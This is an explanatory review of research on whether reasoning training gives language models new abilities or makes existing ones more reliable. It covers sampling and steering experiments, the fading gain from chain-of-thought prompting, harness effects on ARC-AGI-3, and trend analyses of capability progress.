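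*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the effect of the prompt from that of the reward. An OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to show reasoning and give a number. The instruction alone was apparently enough to bring out useful behaviour, which random updates could then strengthen.

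The random-reward result therefore shows that training can draw out a good deal of hidden performance from some models, but not that correct rewards do nothing more. It also casts doubt on other evidence in this debate, since much of it comes from Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500. If a base model has memorised some of a test, it will recall the answers if given enough attempts, and training will seem only to draw out what was already there.

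### Better sampling from the base model

If training only makes likely solutions more likely, a clever way of sampling should have the same effect without changing the weights. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescaling. They set $\alpha$ at 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

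Sharpening whole answers differs from the usual method of making each token choice less random, because it favours words with one strong continuation over words with many weak ones. Suppose one first word leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. With a power of 2, the usual method gives the first word a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the second $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so the second is more likely to be chosen. Sharpening whole answers gives the first word the same weight of 0.16 but the second only $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so the first word, which leads to the most likely answer, is more likely to be chosen.

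No one can calculate the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate. The model writes a block of text, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen earlier point. The method keeps one of the two versions, using a rule that compares their probabilities. After several rounds, the model adds another block. The method needs more inference compute, but no training or answer checker.

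The sampling method came close to GRPO on MATH-500 and beat it on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, with models including Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its answers also stayed more varied than those of the trained models. *Power-SMC* (2026) later sampled from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster, and matched or beat the original method on 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

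Harder problems gave a different picture. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared several ways of getting a trained model's results out of its base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They removed duplicates of these problems from the training data and limited every answer to 8,192 tokens. These are the shares of problems solved with one attempt:

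| Method | AIME, pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, and the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| The trained model's top choice wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Power sampling brought no gain on these problems, and more of its long answers ended in repetition or without a result. Even on MATH-500, it recovered only about 18%, 19% and 27% of the gain from training in the three models tested. That is much less than Karan and Du found, perhaps because the two groups used different base models and trained the comparison models differently.

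Using the trained model's choices worked far better. The two models chose different next tokens at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's token at those positions, and letting the base model write everything else, recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval: 77% to 109%). The trained model always began its answers with "Alright", and making the base model do the same produced about a third of the gain without any further help. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not substitute for the trained model's later choices.

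The base model could write almost all of a good solution. But the combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 borrowed tokens per answer, and each one affected everything the base model wrote after it. The base model did not reliably choose those tokens on its own, and sharpening its probabilities did not help. On AIME, training had therefore done more than make the most likely answers more likely.

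The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. It is evidently possible to keep most of the accuracy gained from training while losing less variety than the trained model did.

### Switching on reasoning from inside

Other researchers looked for the difference in the models' activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Adding a pattern of numbers called a steering vector to the activations can push a model towards a particular behaviour.

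Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid in which the base model writes all the text, guided by steering vectors for several kinds of reasoning behaviour. They used a classifier on the reasoning model's activations to choose when to apply each vector. They conclude that reasoning models mainly learn when to use mechanisms the base model already has. However, the vectors may also contain some of what the reasoning model had learned, because the researchers fitted them to predict that model's next token wherever the two models disagreed.

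*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) complicates this conclusion. It identifies a direction in a base model's activations that makes the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, meaning abandon a line of thought and return to an earlier point. The same direction does not make the base model backtrack, so the reasoning model had learned to use a representation that the base model already had.

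*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) traced which attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, were active as models solved problems. Distillation and fine-tuning added many new heads that stayed active. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, most newly active heads later dropped out, and the few changes that remained mostly reused existing pathways. This fits the finding that distillation widens a model's range more than reinforcement learning does. Tests of what the heads do gave less consistent results. Switching off the new heads in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. Doing the same in a 7-billion-parameter model raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

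### What small open models can show

These experiments require a base model that outsiders can download, sample thousands of times and retrain. OpenAI has not released the base model behind o1, so nobody outside the company can plot its pass@k curve. The evidence comes almost entirely from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero had 671 billion.

The training runs were also shorter than R1-Zero's. The 450 steps in the Omni-MATH experiment used about 460,000 sampled answers, while R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million, each of which could be at least four times as long. A stronger base model also produces more correct answers to learn from, as the STaR experiments showed in 2022. The same kind of training could therefore improve a large model more than a small one, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale training would eventually enable a model to solve problems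 its base model cannot. They also suggest that models might discover more if they could act in an environment and learn from the results over many turns, instead of being graded once per answer.

There is good evidence from open models that short reinforcement learning runs on mathematics problems mostly make existing abilities more reliable. Several groups found this using different methods. The finding cannot be generalized to all reinforcement learning, because the Guru result and the synthetic puzzles show that the outcome can change with the model and the training problems.

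### When reliability is a new ability

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and a trained one solves it nine times in ten. The base model needs 693 attempts for an even chance of one success. If a program can check the answers, as with many coding problems, a patient user could get the solution from the base model, and training has mainly saved inference compute. Without such a check, the user can't pick out the one right answer in a thousand, and a majority vote will probably choose a wrong one, so the trained model can do something for that user that the base model could not.

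The difference grows when a task has many parts. A model that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time finishes the whole task in about 35% of attempts. If it completes each step only once in a thousand tries, the chance of finishing is $10^{-30}$, and no feasible amount of sampling would produce a complete solution. Unless someone can check each step, making the steps reliable creates an ability to complete the whole task. The synthetic puzzles tested the same multiplication in a less extreme form.

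A large gain in reliability can reasonably count as new ability when people judge what a system can do, especially on long tasks. But evidence from open models suggests that most of the skills behind this gain were already in the base model, and reinforcement learning selected and combined them. On hard problems, prompting and sampling still could not recover most of the gain without using a trained model's choices. Retesting 2023 models with better prompts would probably have shown part of the later improvement on easier mathematics, and much less of it on AIME.

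## What became of the gain from prompting once models were trained to reason?

If training has taught models to write out their steps without being prompted, prompting them to do so should add little. Tests published since 2024 mostly support this. But the models still need the steps, and some new ways of running them leave part of their ability unused.

### Where asking for steps ever helped

Asking for steps helped mainly with mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks (those a program could solve, such as sorting words). In September 2024, the month OpenAI announced o1, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct-answer prompts from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy rose only from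 56.1% to 56.8%.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they ran 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Writing steps mainly helped a model carry out a calculation it had already set up, and a separate solver program carried out those calculations better. We therefore can't infer much from a small gain on general knowledge, because the gain there was already small before models were trained to reason.

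Models had also absorbed some of the gain from prompting before o1. Sprague and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems because developers had made this part of post-training. Testers had to ask for a direct answer if they wanted one.

### How the gain shrank

GSM8K allows the longest comparison because researchers have been trying "Let's think step by step" on it since 2022. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are general-purpose models, the latter with improved reasoning scores, and Mathstral is a model that the French company Mistral tuned for mathematics. None of them is a reasoning model like o1. The first row below comes from Kojima and colleagues (2022), and the last column shows the net share of wrong answers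 that the added sentence corrected.

| Model | Problem only | With the sentence | Gain in points | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 10.4% | 40.7% | 30.3 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 | 20% |
| Mathstral (7 billion) | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 | 14% |

A model that already solves 84% of the problems has less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because the sentence also corrected a smaller share of Mathstral's errors than of Llama's. To show the difference, Pushkin and colleagues picked a problem about how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks. Mathstral worked through it in order and got the correct answer, 15 litres. Llama started with an answer of 16 litres, reached 15 in its working, then kept going and ended up back at 16.

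Human-written worked examples, the original method of 2022, now lowered scores. Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with them, almost ten points less than with no examples. With its own solutions as the examples, it scored up to 83.6%, or 85.5% if it had written those solutions after "Let's think step by step". Most of the loss therefore apparently came from having to imitate someone else's style and format. Mistral had reported 77.1%, and Pushkin and colleagues say that such official scores usually come from tests with worked examples. Anyone who compared a new technique with such a score would overstate how much the technique helped.

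The decline was less uniform in programming. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested older and newer models from three families on 218 Python tasks. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the gains from structured prompts shrank or turned negative. The newer Qwen model still benefited substantially from examples, including pairs of right and wrong explanations. These were not reasoning models either.

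Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested models with and without built-in reasoning, using eight kinds of prompt and ten sets of multiple-choice questions. On eight models that ran without built-in reasoning, asking for a chain of thought raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 52.7%. Four other wordings that also asked for reasoning did about as well. On four models with reasoning switched on, average accuracy was 70.8% with a plain prompt and 70.7% with a request for steps. Those models still got 29% of the questions wrong, so a ceiling on the scores can't explain the lack of a gain.

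A much smaller test on harder mathematics had a similar result. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested xAI's Grok-4.1 on 39 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. With reasoning on, the model solved an average of 55.8% with a plain prompt and 54.5% when told to work step by step, across four settings for how randomly it chose its words. Which prompt did better varied by setting, and the difference was at most three problems. They also cite a 2025 study by Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School, which found that chain-of-thought prompts helped reasoning models only minimally.

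There are exceptions. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), a chain-of-thought prompt helped the reasoning version of GPT-5 with a planning task but hurt GPT-5-mini, which more often refused to give a solution or asked for clarification. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports that a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from about 10% to 43% at one level of a spatial reasoning test, while several other models lost points. At the hardest level, many of the losses occurred because the models used up their limited space on reasoning and failed to produce an answer in the required format.

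Developers now advise against chain-of-thought prompts for reasoning models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written around o3 and o4-mini, warns that "think step by step" may not help and can sometimes hinder. OpenAI's later guidance for GPT-5.5 tells users to describe the result they want and to prescribe the steps only when the exact steps matter. Anthropic has recommended general instructions when Claude's long reasoning is on and traditional chain-of-thought prompts when it is off, which implies that the old technique still has some value without built-in reasoning.

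### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Training made the request for steps redundant, but the model still has to write the steps. Researchers have compared the same weights in both modes:

| Model | Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 | 39 olympiad-level problems | 7.4% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 24% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4,348 multiple-choice questions | 61.2% | 73.9% |
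| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3,569 multiple-choice questions | 68.1% | 70.2% |

The Grok figures are averages of all of Salah and Muneer's runs in each mode. The last two rows come from Preet and colleagues. Without its chain of thought, Grok lost almost seven-eighths of its score on the olympiad problems. On the multiple-choice questions, many of which test knowledge, GPT-5.4 kept most of its accuracy and Claude lost only two points.

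Some models still reason when reasoning is turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), the source of the Qwen3 figures, found that the model wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per AIME problem with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. The Qwen3 row therefore compares a long chain of thought with a shorter one, and understates how much the model depends on writing out its reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off setting in such models as a softened form of thinking. Preet and colleagues found in their logs that GPT-5 reasoned on 18% of questions when they hadn't requested it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 used no reasoning tokens in that mode, so their comparisons are the cleanest in the table.

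GPT-5.4's 61.2% also measures what a recent model can do with almost no written steps, since the prompt asked only for the letter of the answer. Preet and colleagues did not try a chain-of-thought prompt on GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, so their data don't show how much of the 12.7-point gap such a prompt would have closed. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, separately measures the ability to answer without written steps, using easy mathematics problems that a model must answer at once. It treats this ability as a risk factor because people can't read reasoning that a model never writes down.

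### Does building the gain in make progress smoother?

There is an argument that it does:

1. A model that people are already using can have a large gain that nobody has found. In 2022, one added sentence raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K by 30 points.
2. Anyone might find such a gain on any day. It then applies immediately to every copy of the model, including for uses that the developer's safety tests never covered.
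3. Training the behaviour into the model uses the gain up. The same sentence then adds little or nothing, so nobody can discover it a second time.
4. From then on, the gain arrives with a new model, which the developer can test before release. Users can also choose how much inference compute to spend, so there are scores in between the old level and the new one.

The evidence on prompting supports the third step well, at least for multiple-choice questions and mathematics. The fourth step is weaker, because building a gain into the next model changes when it arrives and who sees it first, but the whole gain can still arrive in one day, as it did for OpenAI's customers with o1-preview.

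Raising the compute setting doesn't always improve scores gradually either. In Preet and colleagues' tests, turning on a small amount of reasoning took GPT-5.4 from 61.2% to 73.4%, and allowing it eight times as many reasoning tokens added only another 0.6 points. The models used only 7% to 20% of the larger allowance, so raising the limit could make little difference. OpenAI's plots for o1 had shown a much steadier rise on AIME, where problems take longer to work through.

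Another objection is that training can create new gains for people to overlook. A reasoning model produces a lot of reasoning during a long task, and its performance depends on whether the surrounding software keeps that reasoning or discards it. Nobody could have improved performance this way in 2022, because the models had no hidden reasoning to keep.

### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

This happened on ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 successor to the puzzles that o3 had done so well on. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal of each game, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see.

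OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* traced part of the problem to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens and no change to its weights.

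ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, both ways and published the two results on the same day in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction. These are Astra's scores on games that are not public, at each level of reasoning effort:

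| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

None of the 37-point difference between the best scores came from new training or higher spending. The 99.9% run cost \$18,817, less than the \$26,098 for the 62.7% run. In contrast, o3's higher score on ARC-AGI-1 had taken far more compute than its lower one.

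The results give little support to the idea that scores rise steadily with reasoning effort. On the Standard harness, low effort did worse than none, and with the Provider Adapter the effort setting hardly changed the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

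Astra may still have needed written steps to score that 96.7%. A game lasts many turns, and Astra wrote itself notes in its own shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its planned moves. Later turns could build on these notes, much as later steps in a chain of thought build on earlier ones. ARC Prize doesn't explain why the second harness helped so much at a setting that should have left little hidden reasoning to preserve. Compaction may account for most of the improvement, or Astra may have reasoned anyway, as GPT-5 sometimes did in Preet and colleagues' tests.

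OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex already used both settings, so people using those products may have had the gain before July. OpenAI's guide for o3 and o4-mini had also already advised developers to pass earlier reasoning back to the model. The gain was new to the benchmark and to any developer whose own software discarded the reasoning in the same way.

The new model itself also raised the score on the Standard harness by 55 points, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in frontier capabilities, almost the same words Chollet had used about o3 in December 2024. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92 points. Of these, 55 come from the new model and 37 from the change of harness. The split would probably be different if ARC Prize had run Sol with the Provider Adapter on the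 same games, since Sol had also gained from similar settings.

ARC Prize will now report both kinds of score. The Standard harness compares companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter shows what each model can do with the features its developer built for it. In another test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers, planners and other tools for individual games. The Provider Adapter score was already 99.9%, so the benchmark cannot measure how much such tools add.

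## Did measured progress jump, speed up or stay on trend?

Scores on a single benchmark can jump, as they did with o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and with a new harness on ARC-AGI-3, without AI progress as a whole changing pace. To tell whether overall progress changed pace, researchers need a measure that covers many tests and starts well before o1.

### Putting many models on one scale

One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number per model. No single benchmark could cover the whole period, because a test that is hard for the models of 2026 would have given those of 2023 a score near zero. But many models have taken several of the same tests, and these overlaps show how hard each test is compared with the others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the formula:

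$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\left(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\right)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to all the known scores at once gives the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability to 130 and GPT-5's to 150 fixes the scale.

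The other measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers usually study their logarithm, which turns exponential growth into a straight line.

### Eight curves and four metrics

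In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for a change in the rate of progress on both measures and on two indices of its own. One combined several mathematics benchmarks, and the other came from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric. The simplest was a straight line, meaning no change of pace. Another was a line with at most one bend. A third used separate lines for reasoning models and all others, which could differ in height and slope. The remaining five accelerated smoothly, from a slight logarithmic speed-up to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

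A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers tested each curve on models it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions were from later scores. They then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the test. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

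On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose about two to three times as fast, so the study found both a level jump and a slope change. But on each individual metric, several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well. The separate lines also had an advantage over the other curves because they relied on knowing which kind each new model was, and a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known when a new kind was coming.

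Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The scores cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so they might not reveal a break in the trend even if there was one.

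Epoch AI repeated the ECI comparison with data from 1 September 2026. Among models that set a record for their kind, reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. The jump, measured as the gap between the two trend lines on the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, was 4.7 points. Reasoning models then gained almost 8 points a year more than the others, so after about seven months the faster pace had added as much as the jump.

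The jump became clear in December 2024, about three months after the first o1 models were released. For September, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record on the non-reasoning trend line runs from about 127 to 138. The better of the two new models on this index, o1-mini, scored 136.6, near the top of that range. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, when the upper limit was about 139. Even the bottom of o1's own 90% interval, 140.9, was above that limit.

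### A bend before o1

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change of pace to before any reasoning model was released. It used the ECI scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines joined at a bend and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. When Epoch AI resampled the data to measure the uncertainty, 90% of the dates fell between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024.

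The evidence for a bend was moderate. On two standard measures that penalise extra parameters, the bent line beat a single straight line in about 80% and 90% of the resampled datasets. The researchers did not compare the bent line with a smoothly accelerating curve until the April 2026 study.

Analyses of METR's horizons disagree about when the trend bent. The same method put the bend in October 2024, shortly after o1-preview, with progress 40% faster afterwards. Korenblit, a data science student who refitted METR's data, found a bend in early 2024 and a slope more than seven times as steep after it. His comparison gave the bent line 64% of the weight and a straight line 36%, which he called "a lean, not a clear win". *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data are compatible with several trend shapes, including one that eventually levels off.

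A bend before September 2024 doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. The method required the two lines to meet, so it could find a bend but not a jump. If progress followed one line, jumped to a higher one and then rose faster, the best continuous fit would tend to bend before the jump. Epoch AI's later lines for the two kinds of model show how early that bend could appear. If the steep line is extended backwards, it meets the shallow one in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

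But progress also sped up in 2024 among models without long chains of thought. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the September 2026 version of the ECI, and almost a year later the best score was 126.5, from Claude 3 Opus. In the next 12 months, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's straight-line trend of 6 points a year for these models averages the flat year and the fast one. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, which is more than double that average but only a little over a quarter faster than the fast year. The individual scores are uncertain (GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1), so measurement error could explain part of the flat year.

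The size of the change therefore depends on how researchers divide the models. If they compare the best models before and after some date, the faster pace includes the effects of everything that changed in 2024. If they separate reasoning models from the rest, GPT-4.5 falls on the old trend, although it came out five months after o1-mini, which falls on the new one. The difference between the trends then looks like the effect of reasoning, even if other improvements had already raised the pace of both kinds of model.

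The division into reasoning and non-reasoning models is also rough. In the September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI counted seven earlier models and, for simplicity, every model after GPT-4.5 as reasoning models. It counted DeepSeek-V3 as non-reasoning, but notes elsewhere that DeepSeek had partly distilled it from an early version of R1. So some of the progress credited to non-reasoning models may have come from reasoning models.

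### Other explanations for the faster pace

Within a few months, developers spent more inference compute, used more reinforcement learning in post-training and taught models to write long chains of thought. Epoch AI says its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models does not cleanly separate these changes. Reinforcement learning may have begun to raise scores before any company released a model with long reasoning, which would explain an early speed-up in progress. Outsiders can't check this, because companies disclose little about how they trained the leading models of 2024.

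A change in the tests may also explain the acceleration. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests that the ECI and METR's horizons may both show acceleration because they share a measurement flaw, in which case neither confirms the other. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Scores on the newer tests also rise more steeply with capability, with an average $\alpha$ about 1.5 times that of the older ones.

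The ECI formula estimates $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark, so in principle it corrects for this. The correction relies on all benchmarks following the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. If the newer tests follow a different curve, switching to them could make progress look faster even if models were improving at a constant rate.

METR's tasks are similarly divided, with the shortest coming from one collection and most of the longer ones from another. Progress speeds up at about the point where models had mastered the short ones. Lewis says the evidence for his explanation is far from conclusive. His explanation fits the lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2, a single benchmark, but Epoch AI's explanations fit it too. Someone could test Lewis's explanation by recalculating the ECI with only benchmarks that existed before 2024, though these may be too easy to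 distinguish between the strongest recent models.

### How many years ahead was o1?

AI Impacts' method gives a size for the jump in years. The last record before o1-mini was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0, in June 2024. The record had risen by 3.8 points in the 1.27 years since GPT-4, or 3 points a year. Twelve weeks (0.23 years) later, o1-mini scored 136.6, so

$$D = \frac{136.6 - 130.0}{3.0} - 0.23 \approx 2.0 \text{ years}$$

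The answer depends heavily on the earlier trend. These are the results for several reasonable choices, first for o1-mini alone and then for the whole rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 in December 2024:

| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-mini, years ahead | Rise to o1, years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| All non-reasoning records up to GPT-4.5 | 6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
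| All records from December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The 3-point rate follows AI Impacts' rules most closely because it uses only models released before o1-mini. But it is a poor guide to the long-run pace because it covers 15 months, mostly in the flat stretch after GPT-4. The 6-point rate is steadier, but half of the ten models behind it came out after o1-mini, and some of those may have benefited from the same advances. The 11.4-point rate is based on less than four months of progress.

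Errors in the scores also affect the estimate of o1-mini's lead. Its 90% interval runs from 133.0 to 138.0, which puts it 0.8 to 2.4 years ahead of the earlier trend if that trend was 3 points a year, or 0.3 to 1.1 years ahead if it was 6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because its score fixes the scale, but the uncertainty in GPT-4's score makes the earlier rate uncertain. If GPT-4 was at the bottom of its interval, the rate before o1-mini was over 7 points a year and o1-mini was about eight months ahead. If GPT-4 was at the top, the record did not rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the earlier rate was zero and o1-mini's lead in years can't be calculated.

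A calculation in years also assumes that every point represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point rise should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that the distances between models come from assuming an S-shaped curve, much as the distances between IQ scores come from fitting them to a bell curve. He also says that other plausible curves would leave the broad rise of the index much the same. The estimate of one or two years is therefore more uncertain than the error bars show, but a different curve is unlikely to raise it to ten years.

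To be ten years ahead of trend, AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity, o1-mini would have had to score about 31 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet if the trend was 3 points a year, or 61 points above it if the trend was 6. Even the smaller lead would have meant a score of almost 161, which no model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The entire rise from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, was only about 36 points and took more than three years. The threshold is therefore almost impossible to reach on this index, and missing it is weak evidence that an advance was unimportant.

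On METR's measure, o1-preview was not a jump. In the data Epoch AI published with its earlier analysis, the record time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 18.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling about every eight and a half months. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview reached 22.2 minutes. That gain would have taken about nine weeks at the earlier pace, so o1-preview was slightly behind the trend. By December, o1 had reached 39.2 minutes, about three months ahead of the trend. The intervals are again wide, at 11.6 to 40.8 minutes for o1-preview and 9.5 to 34.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

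This is consistent with the level jump that Epoch AI found on the same measure in April 2026. Epoch AI measured the distance between two fitted lines, while AI Impacts' method compares each record with the one before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than doubled the previous best horizon, so the record was already high when o1-preview was released. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, and R1, too, improved much less at fixing software bugs than at competition mathematics.

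### What the gain was worth in training compute

Another way to measure the jump is to ask how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Epoch AI calls this the compute-equivalent gain, and estimated it nearly a year after OpenAI introduced o1:

1. For one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, the researchers collect the training compute and benchmark score of each model.
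2. They fit an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for any amount of compute.
3. They take the score of a reasoning model and read off how much compute the curve would require for it.
4. They divide that amount by the compute that went into the reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart.

GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times its training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, while the reasoning training probably added less than 20%. The researchers repeated the calculation on a practice version of the AIME and the hardest MATH problems, and also for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

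If training compute for leading models grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gain equals $\log 10 / \log 5 \approx 1.4$ years of growth, and a hundredfold gain equals 2.9. This agrees fairly well with the ECI estimate of one or two years, though both estimates rely on similar tests. Earlier progress also came from better algorithms. If those were equivalent to another threefold growth in compute each year, a tenfold gain would put the field only about ten months ahead.

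Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without its long reasoning, so it also allows a rough division of the gain between training and inference compute. The improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 with long reasoning off shows the effect of training, and the further improvement from turning it on shows the effect of inference compute. Epoch AI found that the two contributed about equally. The gains multiply, so an equal split of a tenfold gain means a little over threefold from each. But even with long reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the training effect also came from extra inference compute.

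Epoch AI lists several reasons for doubt. There are few models to fit the curves to, and some may have been trained on test questions. Outsiders don't know which models share a base model. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than its reasoning training. The gain also grows with the amount of reasoning a tester allows, so it has no single value.

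The method may also underestimate the gain. Later models in a family had better algorithms as well as more compute, but the method treats all of their improvement as the result of compute. This overstates the effect of compute, so the estimate of how much compute GPT-4o would have needed is too low.

Estimates are also less reliable at high scores because an S-shaped curve flattens near the top. If the ceiling is 100%, going from 90% to 95% takes almost four times as many doublings of compute as going from 50% to 55%. On an easy benchmark, a few lucky answers can therefore change the estimate a lot.

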